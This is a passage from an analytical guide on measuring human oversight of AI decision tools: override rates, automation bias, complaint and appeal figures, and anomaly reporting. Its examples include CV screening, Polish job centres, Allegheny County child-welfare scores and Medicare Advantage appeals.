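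Overrides that improve results are much stronger evidence against a model than a high override rate, which could also come from staff mistakes. The OCC also warned that model users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. If a loan officer earns a bonus for each loan, few high-side overrides may only mean that the officer has no reason to look for bad approvals.

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which doesn't mention overrides. The new guidance still recommends comparing a model's output with what later happened, including for models that a bank buys from a vendor. But it excludes generative and agentic AI, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and states that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. A policy that cites SR 11-7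 as the reason for counting overrides therefore needs a new legal basis, although the 2011 method is still a good one.

### Two employers with the same override rate

Suppose two employers use the same CV screener, and each receives 2,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Recruiters at each employer override 84 recommendations.

| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 100 |
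| Overrides | 84 | 84 |
| Errors that recruiters corrected | 60 | 4 |
| Right answers that recruiters spoiled | 24 | 80 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 64 | 176 |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 4% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 71% | 5% |

Employers A and B would both report an override rate of 4.2 per cent. Recruiters at Employer A removed more than a third of the errors, but Employer B would have done better to accept every recommendation unread.

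A little algebra shows how much the rate leaves open. Let *E* be the number of wrong recommendations, *O* the number of overrides and *C* the number of overrides that correct an error. After review, *E* − *C* errors remain uncorrected, and staff have added *O* − *C* new ones. The total is

> Wrong decisions after review = *E* + *O* − 2*C*

With 100 wrong recommendations and 84 overrides, the number of wrong decisions after review is 184 − 2*C*, where *C* is the number of overrides that corrected an error. This could be anything from 16, if every override corrected an error, to 184, if none did. Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. This calculation assumes two possible answers and equally bad errors. A hospital would weigh a missed case of sepsis more heavily than an unnecessary check, so overriding the system to flag possible sepsis could be worthwhile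 even if most of those overrides were wrong.

Employer B's figures are about what chance would produce. Since 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a recruiter who overrode 84 at random would correct about four errors. This is a good reason not to give staff a target for overrides, since they could reach any target by disagreeing at random.

Conscientious staff can also make results worse if the system is better than they are. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes an imaginary diagnostic system, DocBot, that is right in 90 per cent of cases, while doctors are right in 80 per cent. If there are only two possible diagnoses and a doctor's mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's, the doctor and DocBot will disagree about 26 patients in every 100. DocBot will be right about 18 of them and the doctor about eight. A doctor who always follows their own judgement will therefore override DocBot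 in 26 per cent of cases and make twice as many errors as DocBot would alone. Human review helps here only if doctors can recognise which patients DocBot is likely to misdiagnose.

### Why staff may accept nearly everything

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or overlook a problem the system didn't flag (an error of omission). A very low override rate can be a sign of automation bias, but it can also occur because staff accept recommendations they disagree with.

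Polish job centres, for example, used a scoring system from 2014 that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could refuse the result, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the government's decision to scrap the system by December 2019, cites early statistics indicating that they did so in just under one case in 100. Most clerks lacked time to consider the decision in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned it. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

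In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent said the system should change. The state audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Someone who saw only the override rate might still have concluded that clerks trusted the system. *How context matters* (2025), an article on oversight in welfare administration, notes that earlier research concentrated on the cognitive limits of staff. Training Polish clerks to recognise automation bias would have done little to help those whose manager prohibited overrides.

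The figure may also have missed some disagreements. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected. The score depended partly on interview answers that clerks selected from fixed lists, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who chose a different option to get a different profile would have appeared in the statistics as agreeing with the system.

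An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS observes that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers were exercising independent judgement. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how often VioGén was wrong and whether officers disagreed with it in those cases.

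### What experiments add

Experiments can settle this because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Their accuracy fell significantly when an AI system suggested the wrong category, regardless of their experience. Explanations do not necessarily help. In another study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for invented patients, and their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

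Screen design can also change the override rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. An employer whose software requires a written justification for every override will therefore probably report a lower rate than one whose recruiters only click a button, even if both groups of recruiters are equally attentive.

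Researchers measure automation bias in different ways. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured it by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. If every decision is either agreement or an override, the agreement rate is 100 per cent minus the override rate. It has the same weakness as the override rate, because high agreement is desirable when the recommendations are right. The experiment also measured participants' accuracy, which an employer reporting only its override rate would not have.

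Another approach is to record people's judgements before they see the recommendation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public. Participants first made an identification, and some then received advice that contradicted it. Switching to a wrong answer that the AI had suggested counted as automation bias, which occurred at rates of 9.0 per cent in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, likewise counts correct first judgements that people abandon for wrong system output. This measure separates the system's influence from ordinary human error, but it covers only errors of commission.

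An employer could borrow this method by having recruiters judge a small sample of CVs before the screener displays its recommendation. The sample would show how often the system changes their minds, and in which direction. Judging CVs this way would take extra time, so the method suits hiring better than emergency care.

Staff may also make the discrimination worse or fail to correct it. In field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A provider that retrains its model as if every override were a correction could therefore build recruiters' prejudices into the next version.

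### Allegheny County's wrongly calculated scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the authorities should investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will be placed outside the home reaches 18, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but workers can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

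The county later discovered that a technical fault had sometimes produced wrong scores, mainly because database queries returned zeros in place of nonzero values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. The fault provided rare evidence from outside the laboratory, because no ethics board would have let researchers show false scores to people making real decisions about children. The analysis covered 11,802 reports, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

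Workers sent 66 per cent of the cases labelled mandatory for investigation and overrode the label in the other 34 per cent. When the label was wrong, they overrode it more often, in 43 per cent of cases, but still followed it in 57 per cent.

Hotline workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 per cent for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30 per cent otherwise. Social workers then visited the referred families and opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. This helps confirm the hotline workers' judgement, though nobody visited the families they had screened out.

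Other evidence is less encouraging. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) reports an experiment in which people adjusted recommendations with large errors less often, and by less, than those with small errors. Allegheny's workers were just as likely to investigate a high-risk case when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

The difference may come from what the workers could see. Allegheny's workers heard the content of the call and could look up the correct records in the original database. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped, but they studied past decisions and could not test each condition separately. They also question whether workers who started after the tool was introduced would do as well. A recruiter who sees only the screener's summary of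 a CV has much less information.

The recalculated score was still only a prediction, so a worker who departed from it was not necessarily wrong. Workers were also meant to consider matters outside the score, such as recent investigations and available staff. Some of the 34 per cent may therefore reflect a shortage of investigators, from which the tool's developer could learn nothing about its accuracy.

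### Alerts in hospitals

Very high override rates for clinical alerts can be justified, because many alerts are false alarms. When Epic's original sepsis model raised an alert at the University of Michigan, only about one patient in eight had sepsis. Ideally, clinicians would therefore have overridden about 88 per cent of alerts. If they had overridden only 20 per cent, they would have been accepting thousands of false alarms.

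Clinicians who rightly dismiss seven alerts in a row may also dismiss the eighth, which is real. A hospital could investigate this by recording whether the clinician closed the alert without looking at the patient, checked the patient and found no sepsis, or started treatment. If it recorded the first two as "overridden", it could not tell neglect from careful examination.

The override rate also depends on the alert threshold. A hospital that raises the threshold will usually get fewer false alarms and a lower override rate, even though its clinicians trust the system no more than before. It may also miss more patients. The override rate could not include the sepsis cases that Epic's model missed at Michigan, because staff had no alert to override. A hospital has to count missed cases separately, including those that staff found without an alert and those that the chart later confirmed.

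### Review time, reasons and outcomes

The easiest figure to add is how long staff spend on each recommendation. If recruiters spent 20 hours on 2,000 recommendations, they averaged 36 seconds per recommendation. The median (the time that half of the reviews fall below) is more useful than the average, which can be misleading because a recruiter may leave an application open during lunch. The share of reviews that took less than, say, ten seconds would show whether recruiters were approving a large part of the work almost unread.

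A short review can still be careful. Rejecting an applicant who lacks a compulsory nursing licence may take five seconds. The employer should test how long a careful recruiter needs for typical easy and difficult applications, and compare actual review times with the results.

Override records are much more useful to the provider when they include reasons. A recruiter might override a rejection because the screener misread a foreign qualification, because it ignored relevant voluntary work, or because the employer urgently needed more candidates. The misread qualification clearly points to a fault in the software, the ignored voluntary work suggests that the model lacks a relevant factor, and the shortage of candidates concerns only the employer. FICO also advises lenders to find out why an employee often overrides scores, since the employee may misunderstand the score or may have noticed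 that the model is deteriorating.

Asking staff why they overrode the system can reduce the number of overrides, however, because people correct fewer errors when doing so takes effort. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that disagreeing with a system may require more justification than agreeing with it. The employer can limit this problem by offering a short list of reasons to click, with an optional text box. It could also ask for a reason for a random sample of acceptances, so that agreeing is not always quicker.

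To find out whether overrides were right, the employer has to compare them with a later outcome or an independent judgement. It could report how many of the 70 applicants whom recruiters saved from rejection later received a job offer. Offers are imperfect evidence, since the hiring manager may make the same mistakes as the recruiter, but they are easy to count. For high-side overrides, which normally leave no outcome to check, FICO suggests that lenders with many of them approve a small portion and see how those accounts perform.

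Independent review can fill some of the remaining gaps. A second recruiter could judge a sample of applications without seeing the system's recommendation or the colleague's decision. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10 per cent of decision logs as an example sampling rate and recommends including different types of outcome. The sample must include recommendations that staff accepted as well as those they overrode, because the errors staff missed are found only among the accepted ones.

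Such a sample may still be too small. Employers A and B each accepted 1,916 recommendations, of which 40 were wrong at A and 96 at B. A 10 per cent sample would contain about four errors at A and ten at B, and chance could easily bring those numbers closer together. Reviewing all 84 overrides at each employer would distinguish them far more clearly, since 60 were right at A and only four at B.

### Planted test cases

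The most direct way to learn whether staff notice errors is to show them deliberate ones. Airport security does this with *Threat Image Projection*, software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells operators whether they caught them. The EDPS presents the method as a model for keeping people attentive when real threats are rare. Its checklist recommends regularly inserting anomalies and measuring how accurately and quickly staff respond, provided that the tests don't harm their performance or any individual.

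For the CV screener, the provider could prepare invented applications with wrong recommendations attached and mix them with real ones. The provider is well placed to do this because it knows which mistakes the model tends to make, which might include misreading career breaks as unemployment. The employer would have to ensure that no invented applicant took an interview slot from a real one, and leave the test cases out of the ordinary override figures.

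The test should also include invented applications with correct recommendations, because otherwise a recruiter who overrode everything would get a perfect score. Employer A's recruiters would override about 60 per cent of the planted errors and just over 1 per cent of the correct recommendations. Employer B's would override about 4 per cent of each, which would show that they could not tell right from wrong recommendations.

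Planted cases can even help to estimate how many errors the system makes. If staff catch 60 per cent of planted errors, and later evidence confirms that they corrected 60 real ones, the system probably made about 100:

> Estimated number of errors = real errors corrected ÷ share of planted errors caught

At Employer B, four corrections divided by 4 per cent also gives an estimate of 100 errors. The provider could then tell that the software was performing equally well at both employers and that the difference was in the reviewing. The estimate is reliable only if planted errors are about as hard to notice as real ones. If they are too obvious, staff will catch a larger share of them than of real errors, and the estimate will be too low.

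Small tests give imprecise results. If recruiters catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true share they catch could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 53 to 67 per cent, but a small employer might need a year to collect 200 results. It should report totals for the whole team, which give the provider what it needs and are easier to reconcile with the limits on monitoring individual workers.

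### Fixed warning bands

Compliance guides disagree about which override rates indicate a problem. Some treat a rate below 2 to 5 per cent as a sign of automation bias and one above 20 to 30 per cent as a sign that the system is performing badly. Anaptyss' *SR 11-7 Compliance*, a vendor's guide for banks, suggests an alert when overrides exceed 5 per cent in a quarter, because the model may be deficient. A bank that set the threshold for both automation bias and model deficiency at 5 per cent would receive a warning at almost any override rate.

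| Case | Override rate | Reading under the bands | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 4.2% | Acceptable or too low | Errors fell from 100 to 64 |
| Employer B | 4.2% | Acceptable or too low | Errors rose from 100 to 176 |
| Polish job centres | Just under 1% | Too low | Clerks lacked time and feared their supervisors |
| VioGén | 5% | Borderline | Unknown whether officers disagreed in the right cases |
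| DocBot and a doctor | 26% | Acceptable or too high | Errors doubled |
| Allegheny's "mandatory" cases | 34% | Too high | Workers overrode wrong labels more often |
| Sepsis alerts, perfect clinicians | 88% | Too high | Every override was right |

The lower band would have raised a justified alarm in Poland, and it is a reasonable prompt to ask whether staff have the time and permission to disagree. The upper band is less useful because it would treat ideal behaviour in a hospital as a problem. Neither band can distinguish Employer A from Employer B. There seems to be no good evidence for applying the same percentages to CV screening, child protection and sepsis alerts. As DLA Piper notes, almost no overrides may mean that the system performs excellently or that staff rely on it too much, and a high rate can come from poor calibration, inadequate training or a confusing interface.

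A provider can calculate a more suitable range for its own product. The expected override rate is the share of recommendations that are wrong multiplied by the share of those that staff overrule, plus the share that are right multiplied by the share of those that staff overrule. Suppose the screener is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and the provider wants recruiters to overrule at least 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations and no more than 2 per cent of the right ones. The lowest acceptable rate is 3 per cent, if recruiters overrule 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations and none of the right ones. The highest is 6.9 per cent, if they overrule all of the wrong recommendations and 2 per cent of the right ones.

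This range applies to one version of one product, so the provider would have to recalculate it after an update. With 2,000 reviews a month and an underlying rate of 4.2 per cent, the employer should expect monthly figures to vary randomly between about 3.3 and 5.1 per cent. A fall to 1.5 per cent without a new version would need an explanation, such as a heavier workload or a new manager who dislikes overrides.

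Employer B's 4.2 per cent is still inside the calculated range, so it would not raise an alarm there either. The provider would find the problem only through the planted cases or a check of the 84 overrides.

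## Counting and reporting complaints and appeals

When a recruiter accepts a wrong recommendation to reject an applicant, the applicant may be the only person who suspects a mistake. A complaint from that applicant is evidence of an error that a count of overrides would miss, because the recruiter didn't override the recommendation.

Complaints reveal only some errors. Applicants complain about rejections, but nobody complains about a mistaken invitation to an interview, and few people report that a benefits office has paid them too much. Many people harmed by an error don't complain either, so a provider can learn very little from the number of complaints alone.

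### Four figures and their denominators

A deployer should count the complaints it receives, formal appeals, and complaints to an authority, and record the share of each that succeeds. A complaint is any message in which an affected person objects to a decision or to how the deployer reached it. An appeal is a request for a new decision under a procedure that requires someone to make one. Benefits offices usually have such a procedure, but employers rarely offer one to rejected applicants.

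A complaint should count if the system influenced the decision, whether or not the person mentions AI. An applicant who writes that she meets every requirement in the advertisement may never have heard of the AI screener, so the employer has to check whether it made a recommendation about her. An employer that counted only complaints that mention AI might record almost none.

> Complaint rate = complaints and appeals about decisions the system influenced ÷ number of such decisions × 1,000

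In the CV-screening example, four complaints about 2,000 decisions give a complaint rate of 2 per 1,000. But the employer advanced 656 of the applicants, who had little reason to complain. It rejected the other 1,344, so there were about 3 complaints per 1,000 rejections. The provider needs both figures to compare employers that reject different shares of their applicants.

| Figure | Divide by | What can distort it |
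|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the deployer | Decisions the system influenced | One person complains several times |
| Formal appeals | Decisions that people could appeal | The deployer shortens the deadline |
| Complaints to an authority | Decisions the system influenced | The deployer never hears of them |
| Share upheld | Complaints or appeals that have a result | Unfinished cases |

If an applicant complains about a decision to the employer and then to an authority, the table should include both complaints, but the complaint rate should count the decision only once. The share upheld should exclude unfinished cases. An employer that received 12 complaints, decided eight and upheld two should report 25 per cent upheld, not 17.

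Each complaint also needs a link to the version of the system that made the recommendation. Suppose the provider installs a new version on 1 March, and someone whom the employer rejected on 20 February complains on 10 March. An employer that counts complaints by date of arrival would wrongly attribute this one to the new version. Grouping complaints by the date of the decision avoids this, but recent months will show too few complaints because some have yet to arrive. The employer can correct for that by counting only complaints that arrive within, say, 90 days of the decision, and waiting until 90 days after a month ends before comparing it with other months.

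The AI Act generally lets deployers delete logs after six months. A deployer should keep the log for any decision under complaint until the case is closed, or it may be unable to find out what the system recommended.

### Complaint channels in the AI Act

The AI Act has no general requirement for deployers to run a complaints desk. Three of its articles deal with complaints or explanations, but each is limited in scope, as the amended text published by Osborne Clarke shows.

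Article 27, on the fundamental rights assessment, comes closest to requiring a complaints process. The deployers it covers must describe their complaint arrangements, so they presumably need to have some, but the article does not set a deadline for answering complaints or require deployers to record them. It does not cover most private employers that use a CV screener.

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article gives the complainant no right to a new decision. A system can comply with the Act and still make mistakes, so an applicant it wrongly rejected may have no infringement to complain about. Article 85 does not require the authority to tell the deployer or the provider about a complaint, although the provider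 would probably learn of it if the authority began to evaluate the system.

Article 86 gives affected persons a right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but does not have to reconsider it. The right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are Annex I products, such as many AI medical devices. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides it.

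Deployers should count requests for an explanation separately from complaints. Someone who asks for an explanation may already suspect an error, and the answer may settle the matter or give them the facts they need to complain. Articles 85 and 86 are in the same chapter as Articles 72 and 73, so it is likewise uncertain whether they have had any practical effect since August 2026.

No article requires deployers to forward complaints to the provider routinely, but a complaint can reveal a serious incident, which deployers must report. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If an employer investigates a complaint and finds that the screener led it to discriminate unlawfully, it would probably have to inform the provider immediately. An employer that never investigates complaints is less likely to discover such an incident and have to report it.

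### Why the number of complaints is a poor measure of harm

A person affected by an AI system's error usually has to know that the deployer used AI, suspect a mistake and think complaining is worth the effort before they will complain about the system. Suppose half of wrongly rejected applicants know that an AI system screened them, a quarter of those suspect a mistake, and 40 per cent of those who suspect one complain. The share who complain is then 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 5 per cent.

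If the employer wrongly rejects 80 applicants a month and 5 per cent of them complain, it will receive four complaints. It would also receive four if it wrongly rejected 200 applicants and only 2 per cent complained. The provider would see the same complaint rate in both cases, although the employer did two and a half times as much harm in the second. In practice, complaints are even harder to interpret because some come from applicants whom the employer was right to reject.

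Suppose the first employer introduces a complaint form that requires applicants to create an account and upload proof of identity. If only 20 per cent of those who suspect a mistake now complain, the employer will receive two complaints a month. It could report that complaints had halved, but it would still be wrongly rejecting 80 people.

Complaints can also rise because people are better informed, even if the system has not got worse. Article 26 will require deployers of Annex III systems that make, or help make, decisions about people to tell those people that the system is being used. If all 80 wrongly rejected applicants knew about the screener, and nothing else changed, complaints would rise from the original four to eight. A provider that did not know about the new notices might conclude that its latest update had made the screener worse. Deployers should therefore report any change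 to their notices or complaint procedure along with their complaint figures.

Complaints may also be a poor guide to which groups suffer most. People are probably less likely to complain if they do not speak the employer's language well, or if they fear that complaining will harm their chances of another job there. A low complaint rate among recent immigrants would therefore be weak evidence that the screener treats them fairly.

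Complaint counts also vary by chance. An employer that averages four complaints a month should expect between one and eight in most months, so it could easily miss a real doubling of the rate. A provider that combines the figures from all 30 employers can detect a rise much sooner.

Checking a random sample of rejections is a better way to tell whether 80 or 200 of them were wrongful. If an independent recruiter reviewed 134 of the 1,344 rejections, about eight would be wrong in the first case and about 20 in the second. To help explain why complaints were rare, the employer could also ask some rejected applicants whether they knew about the screener and whether they considered complaining.

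### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

The best figures on appeals come from American health insurance. Medicare is the federal programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In 2024 about 33 million people in Medicare had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. These insurers require *prior authorisation* for many services, which means they cover a service only if they have approved it beforehand.

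*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, uses data that insurers must send to the government. In 2024 insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests for prior authorisation. People appealed only 11.5 per cent of the refusals, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019, but insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed refusals at least in part.

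That makes roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, while about 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. The reversals alone amount to 9 per cent of all refusals. If the unchallenged refusals had been appealed and reversed at the same rate, there would have been 3.3 million reversals in total. The true figure may well be lower, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but it cannot be determined from the appeals data.

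A reversal does not always mean the insurer made a mistake. As KFF notes, the original request may have lacked required documents, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse it on the information it had. Even then, the patient may have waited longer for care that the insurer eventually approved.

These figures cover decisions made with and without AI, so they are not evidence about the accuracy of any AI system. The government also did not collect them by type of service. It is testing more detailed reporting in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. A provider that receives only total complaints from each deployer will have the same difficulty locating the problem.

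Comparing insurers shows why the denominator matters. UnitedHealth Group and Elevance Health each refused about 13 requests per 100 customers. UnitedHealth seems three times as strict when refusals are measured as a share of requests (12.8 per cent against 4.2 per cent), because it handled 1.0 request per customer while Elevance handled 3.0.

### What the share upheld adds

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorisation for far fewer services. In its 2022 figures, the types of decision people appealed most often were not always those most likely to be reversed.

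| Service | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |

Almost two thirds of appeals over medical equipment succeeded, but someone who looked only at the number of appeals might overlook this. The high success rate could mean that many refusals of equipment were wrong and few patients challenged them, or that only patients with very strong cases appealed. This is a good reason to check a sample of the equipment refusals that nobody appealed. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all refusals that appeals reversed, which was about 5 per cent for ambulances and 1 per cent for equipment.

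The share upheld also depends on who decides. Medicare Advantage insurers reconsider their own refusals, and the share they reversed ranged from 51.0 per cent at Kaiser to 95.5 per cent at Centene. These figures alone don't show how good the first decisions were, because an insurer may reverse many refusals out of generosity on appeal, or few because its appeals staff defend their colleagues. For the CV screener, the complaint should go to a recruiter who did not make the original decision and who reads the CV before seeing the recommendation.

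Employers should also record why a complaint succeeded. The original decision may have been wrong on the information available, the applicant may have supplied new information, or the employer may have given way to avoid a dispute. Only the first reason clearly indicates an error. If an employer reports that it received 48 complaints in a year and upheld 30 for that reason, the provider knows that at least 30 decisions were wrong, but not how many other applicants were affected by the same error and didn't complain.

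### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth shows how easily people can mistake the share of successful appeals for an error rate. The suit concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care patients will need after they leave hospital. UnitedHealth bought the tool's developer, naviHealth, in 2020. The plaintiffs and UnitedHealth disagree about how the company uses the estimates.

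In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the estate of Gene Lokken and seven other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict model in place of doctors to refuse care. They also allege that the company knew the model had a 90 per cent error rate and relied on only about 0.2 per cent of customers appealing.

The plaintiffs infer the 90 per cent error rate from their belief that more than 90 per cent of appealed refusals are reversed. They take the 0.2 per cent appeal rate from an earlier KFF study of a different market, the plans people buy under the Affordable Care Act. Even if both rates were right for UnitedHealth, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 would remain untested, so nobody could conclude that 90 per cent of them were wrong. The reversals also would not show whether the model or a human reviewer had caused the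 mistakes.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies these allegations and argues that the reversal figure appears to cover the whole market. In its case summary in the joint *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the company stated that physicians made the disputed decisions. Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that a spokesperson for Optum, another part of the group, said the tool helps to inform care providers and families about what a patient may need and does not determine coverage.

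No court has yet decided who is right. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) allowed two of the seven claims, both based on the insurance contracts, to continue. At that stage the court had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true. The same court's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works, who oversees it and what incentives staff had. The order did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

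The 2026 order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding is better evidence than the alleged error rate, and it fits the plaintiffs' account. But it does not establish that the tool caused the increase or that the additional refusals were wrong.

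A trial is at least a year away. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and sets a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. These dates may move, since in its September *Minute Entry* (2026) the court extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to others.

The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth issued new refusals soon after patients won appeals, and that it paid the few claims that reached the last stages to avoid a final ruling. UnitedHealth denies this. Any deployer that did behave this way would have misleading appeal figures. A patient who won once, received another refusal and gave up would count as a success, while a claim paid just before the ruling might not count at all. Deployers should therefore report the final result for each affected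 person, including cases they conceded before a ruling.

### Separating the system from the deployer's policy

A provider can correct its software but not an employer's hiring policy, so the employer needs to sort complaints before it sends them. A useful test is whether a careful recruiter, applying the same policy to the same CV without the screener, would have made the same decision. If so, the complaint is probably about the policy. The employer in the example might sort its four complaints like this:

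| The applicant's objection | What the employer finds | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "I have the nursing degree you asked for" | The screener did not recognise a Romanian degree | System |
| "Four years' experience should be enough" | The employer requires five | Policy |
| "You rejected me because I took parental leave" | The employer had turned on a setting that favours unbroken employment | System and policy |
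| "I met all the requirements" | The screener recommended advancing the applicant, but the recruiter refused | Staff decision |

The parental leave complaint needs to go to the provider even though the employer chose the setting. The provider designed the setting and may have recommended it, and other employers may be using it without realising its effect. The provider also needs the number of complaints in the other categories, because otherwise it cannot tell whether an employer received no complaints about the screener or classified them all as policy complaints.

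When classifying complaints, the employer may prefer to blame the software, and the provider may prefer to blame the employer's settings. The employer should therefore send the provider a short description of what it found, without the applicant's name, and let the provider challenge the category. The report should also have a category for complaints that remain unclear, so that nobody has to guess.

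The complaint about the Romanian degree is probably the most useful of the four. The provider can test whether the screener misreads other Romanian qualifications, correct the fault and tell all 30 employers which applications to check again. Some of those applications may come from people who never complained because they did not know the screener had misread their degree.

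## Reporting anomalies and escalating them to the other organisation

Override and complaint figures usually reach the provider weeks after the events they describe. Some problems need attention sooner, and staff may notice strange behaviour that neither figure would show. Deployers therefore also need to report *anomalies*, meaning system behaviour that differs from what they would expect from the instructions for use or past experience.

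People can report an anomaly without knowing its cause. For example, a recruiter who sees the CV screener reject 30 qualified nurses in one morning may not know whether the software, the employer's settings or the applications caused this. But the definition of an anomaly is so broad that some recruiters would report everything and others nothing, so the provider should specify which types to report.

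### Five types of anomaly

| Type | Example | When to report |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift in outputs | The screener recommends advancing 24 per cent of applicants, down from 30 per cent the month before | The share leaves its normal range |
| Error repeated across cases | It ignores work experience gained in the armed forces | Two cases seem to have the same cause |
| Difference between groups | It advances 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of similarly qualified women | Chance is an unlikely explanation |
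| Use outside the intended purpose | A manager uses it to choose which employees to make redundant | Always |
| Near miss caught by staff | It attaches one applicant's assessment to another's file, and a recruiter notices in time | Always |

The normal range depends on the number of recommendations. If an employer receives 2,000 a month and the screener usually advances 30 per cent of applicants, random variation alone would leave that share between about 28 and 32 per cent in most months. A fall to 24 per cent therefore has some other cause, but that cause may be harmless, such as a job advertisement that attracted less qualified people. The employer should report the fall and mention the advertisement.

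Differences between groups are harder to detect at small employers. If the screener treats equally qualified men and women alike, a gap of six percentage points or more would arise by chance in about one month in 400 when 1,000 of each apply each month, but in about one month in three when only 100 of each apply. A small employer should still send its numbers, because the provider can add them to those of other employers.

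Many employers don't record applicants' ethnicity, so they can't look for differences between ethnic groups. The European Union's July 2026 amendment removed one legal obstacle by allowing deployers to process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards.

Deployers have more reason to hide use outside the intended purpose than any other type of anomaly. The manager misusing the screener may be the only person who knows, and changing a system's purpose can make the employer its provider in law, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider still needs to know, because other employers may be doing the same thing and the instructions may need a clearer warning.

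A near miss would appear in the monthly figures as just another override, if at all. It should be reported separately because the next recruiter may not notice the error. However, if an employer reported all 84 of its monthly overrides as near misses, the important ones would be hard to find. A sensible rule is to report an error as a near miss if it could have caused serious harm, or if staff caught it by luck rather than through their normal checks.

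Standard Intelligence, in a compliance guide for providers, recommends that each report give the system version, the date and time, what happened, what the deployer expected and any supporting evidence. An employer that deploys the system should also report its own settings, since a fault may appear only at a particular cut-off score.

### Three ways to detect anomalies

Staff can notice when an output makes no sense, which requires knowledge that software usually lacks. But each person sees only a few cases. If an error affects one applicant in 500, an employer with 2,000 applicants a month will have about four cases a month. With eight recruiters, the same person may never see two of them. Someone therefore has to collect the individual reports and compare them.

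*Telemetry* is data that software automatically sends from the deployer's systems to the provider. It can show within hours that the screener has started rejecting more applicants or crashing more often. Standard Intelligence suggests sending summaries instead of individual records, which protects applicants' data but hides errors that cancel out. If the screener wrongly rejects 20 nurses and wrongly advances 20 drivers, its totals stay the same. Telemetry also does not record what recruiters do outside the screener. If the connection fails, the provider may assume that the screener is working normally, so the software should send a signal even when there is nothing to report.

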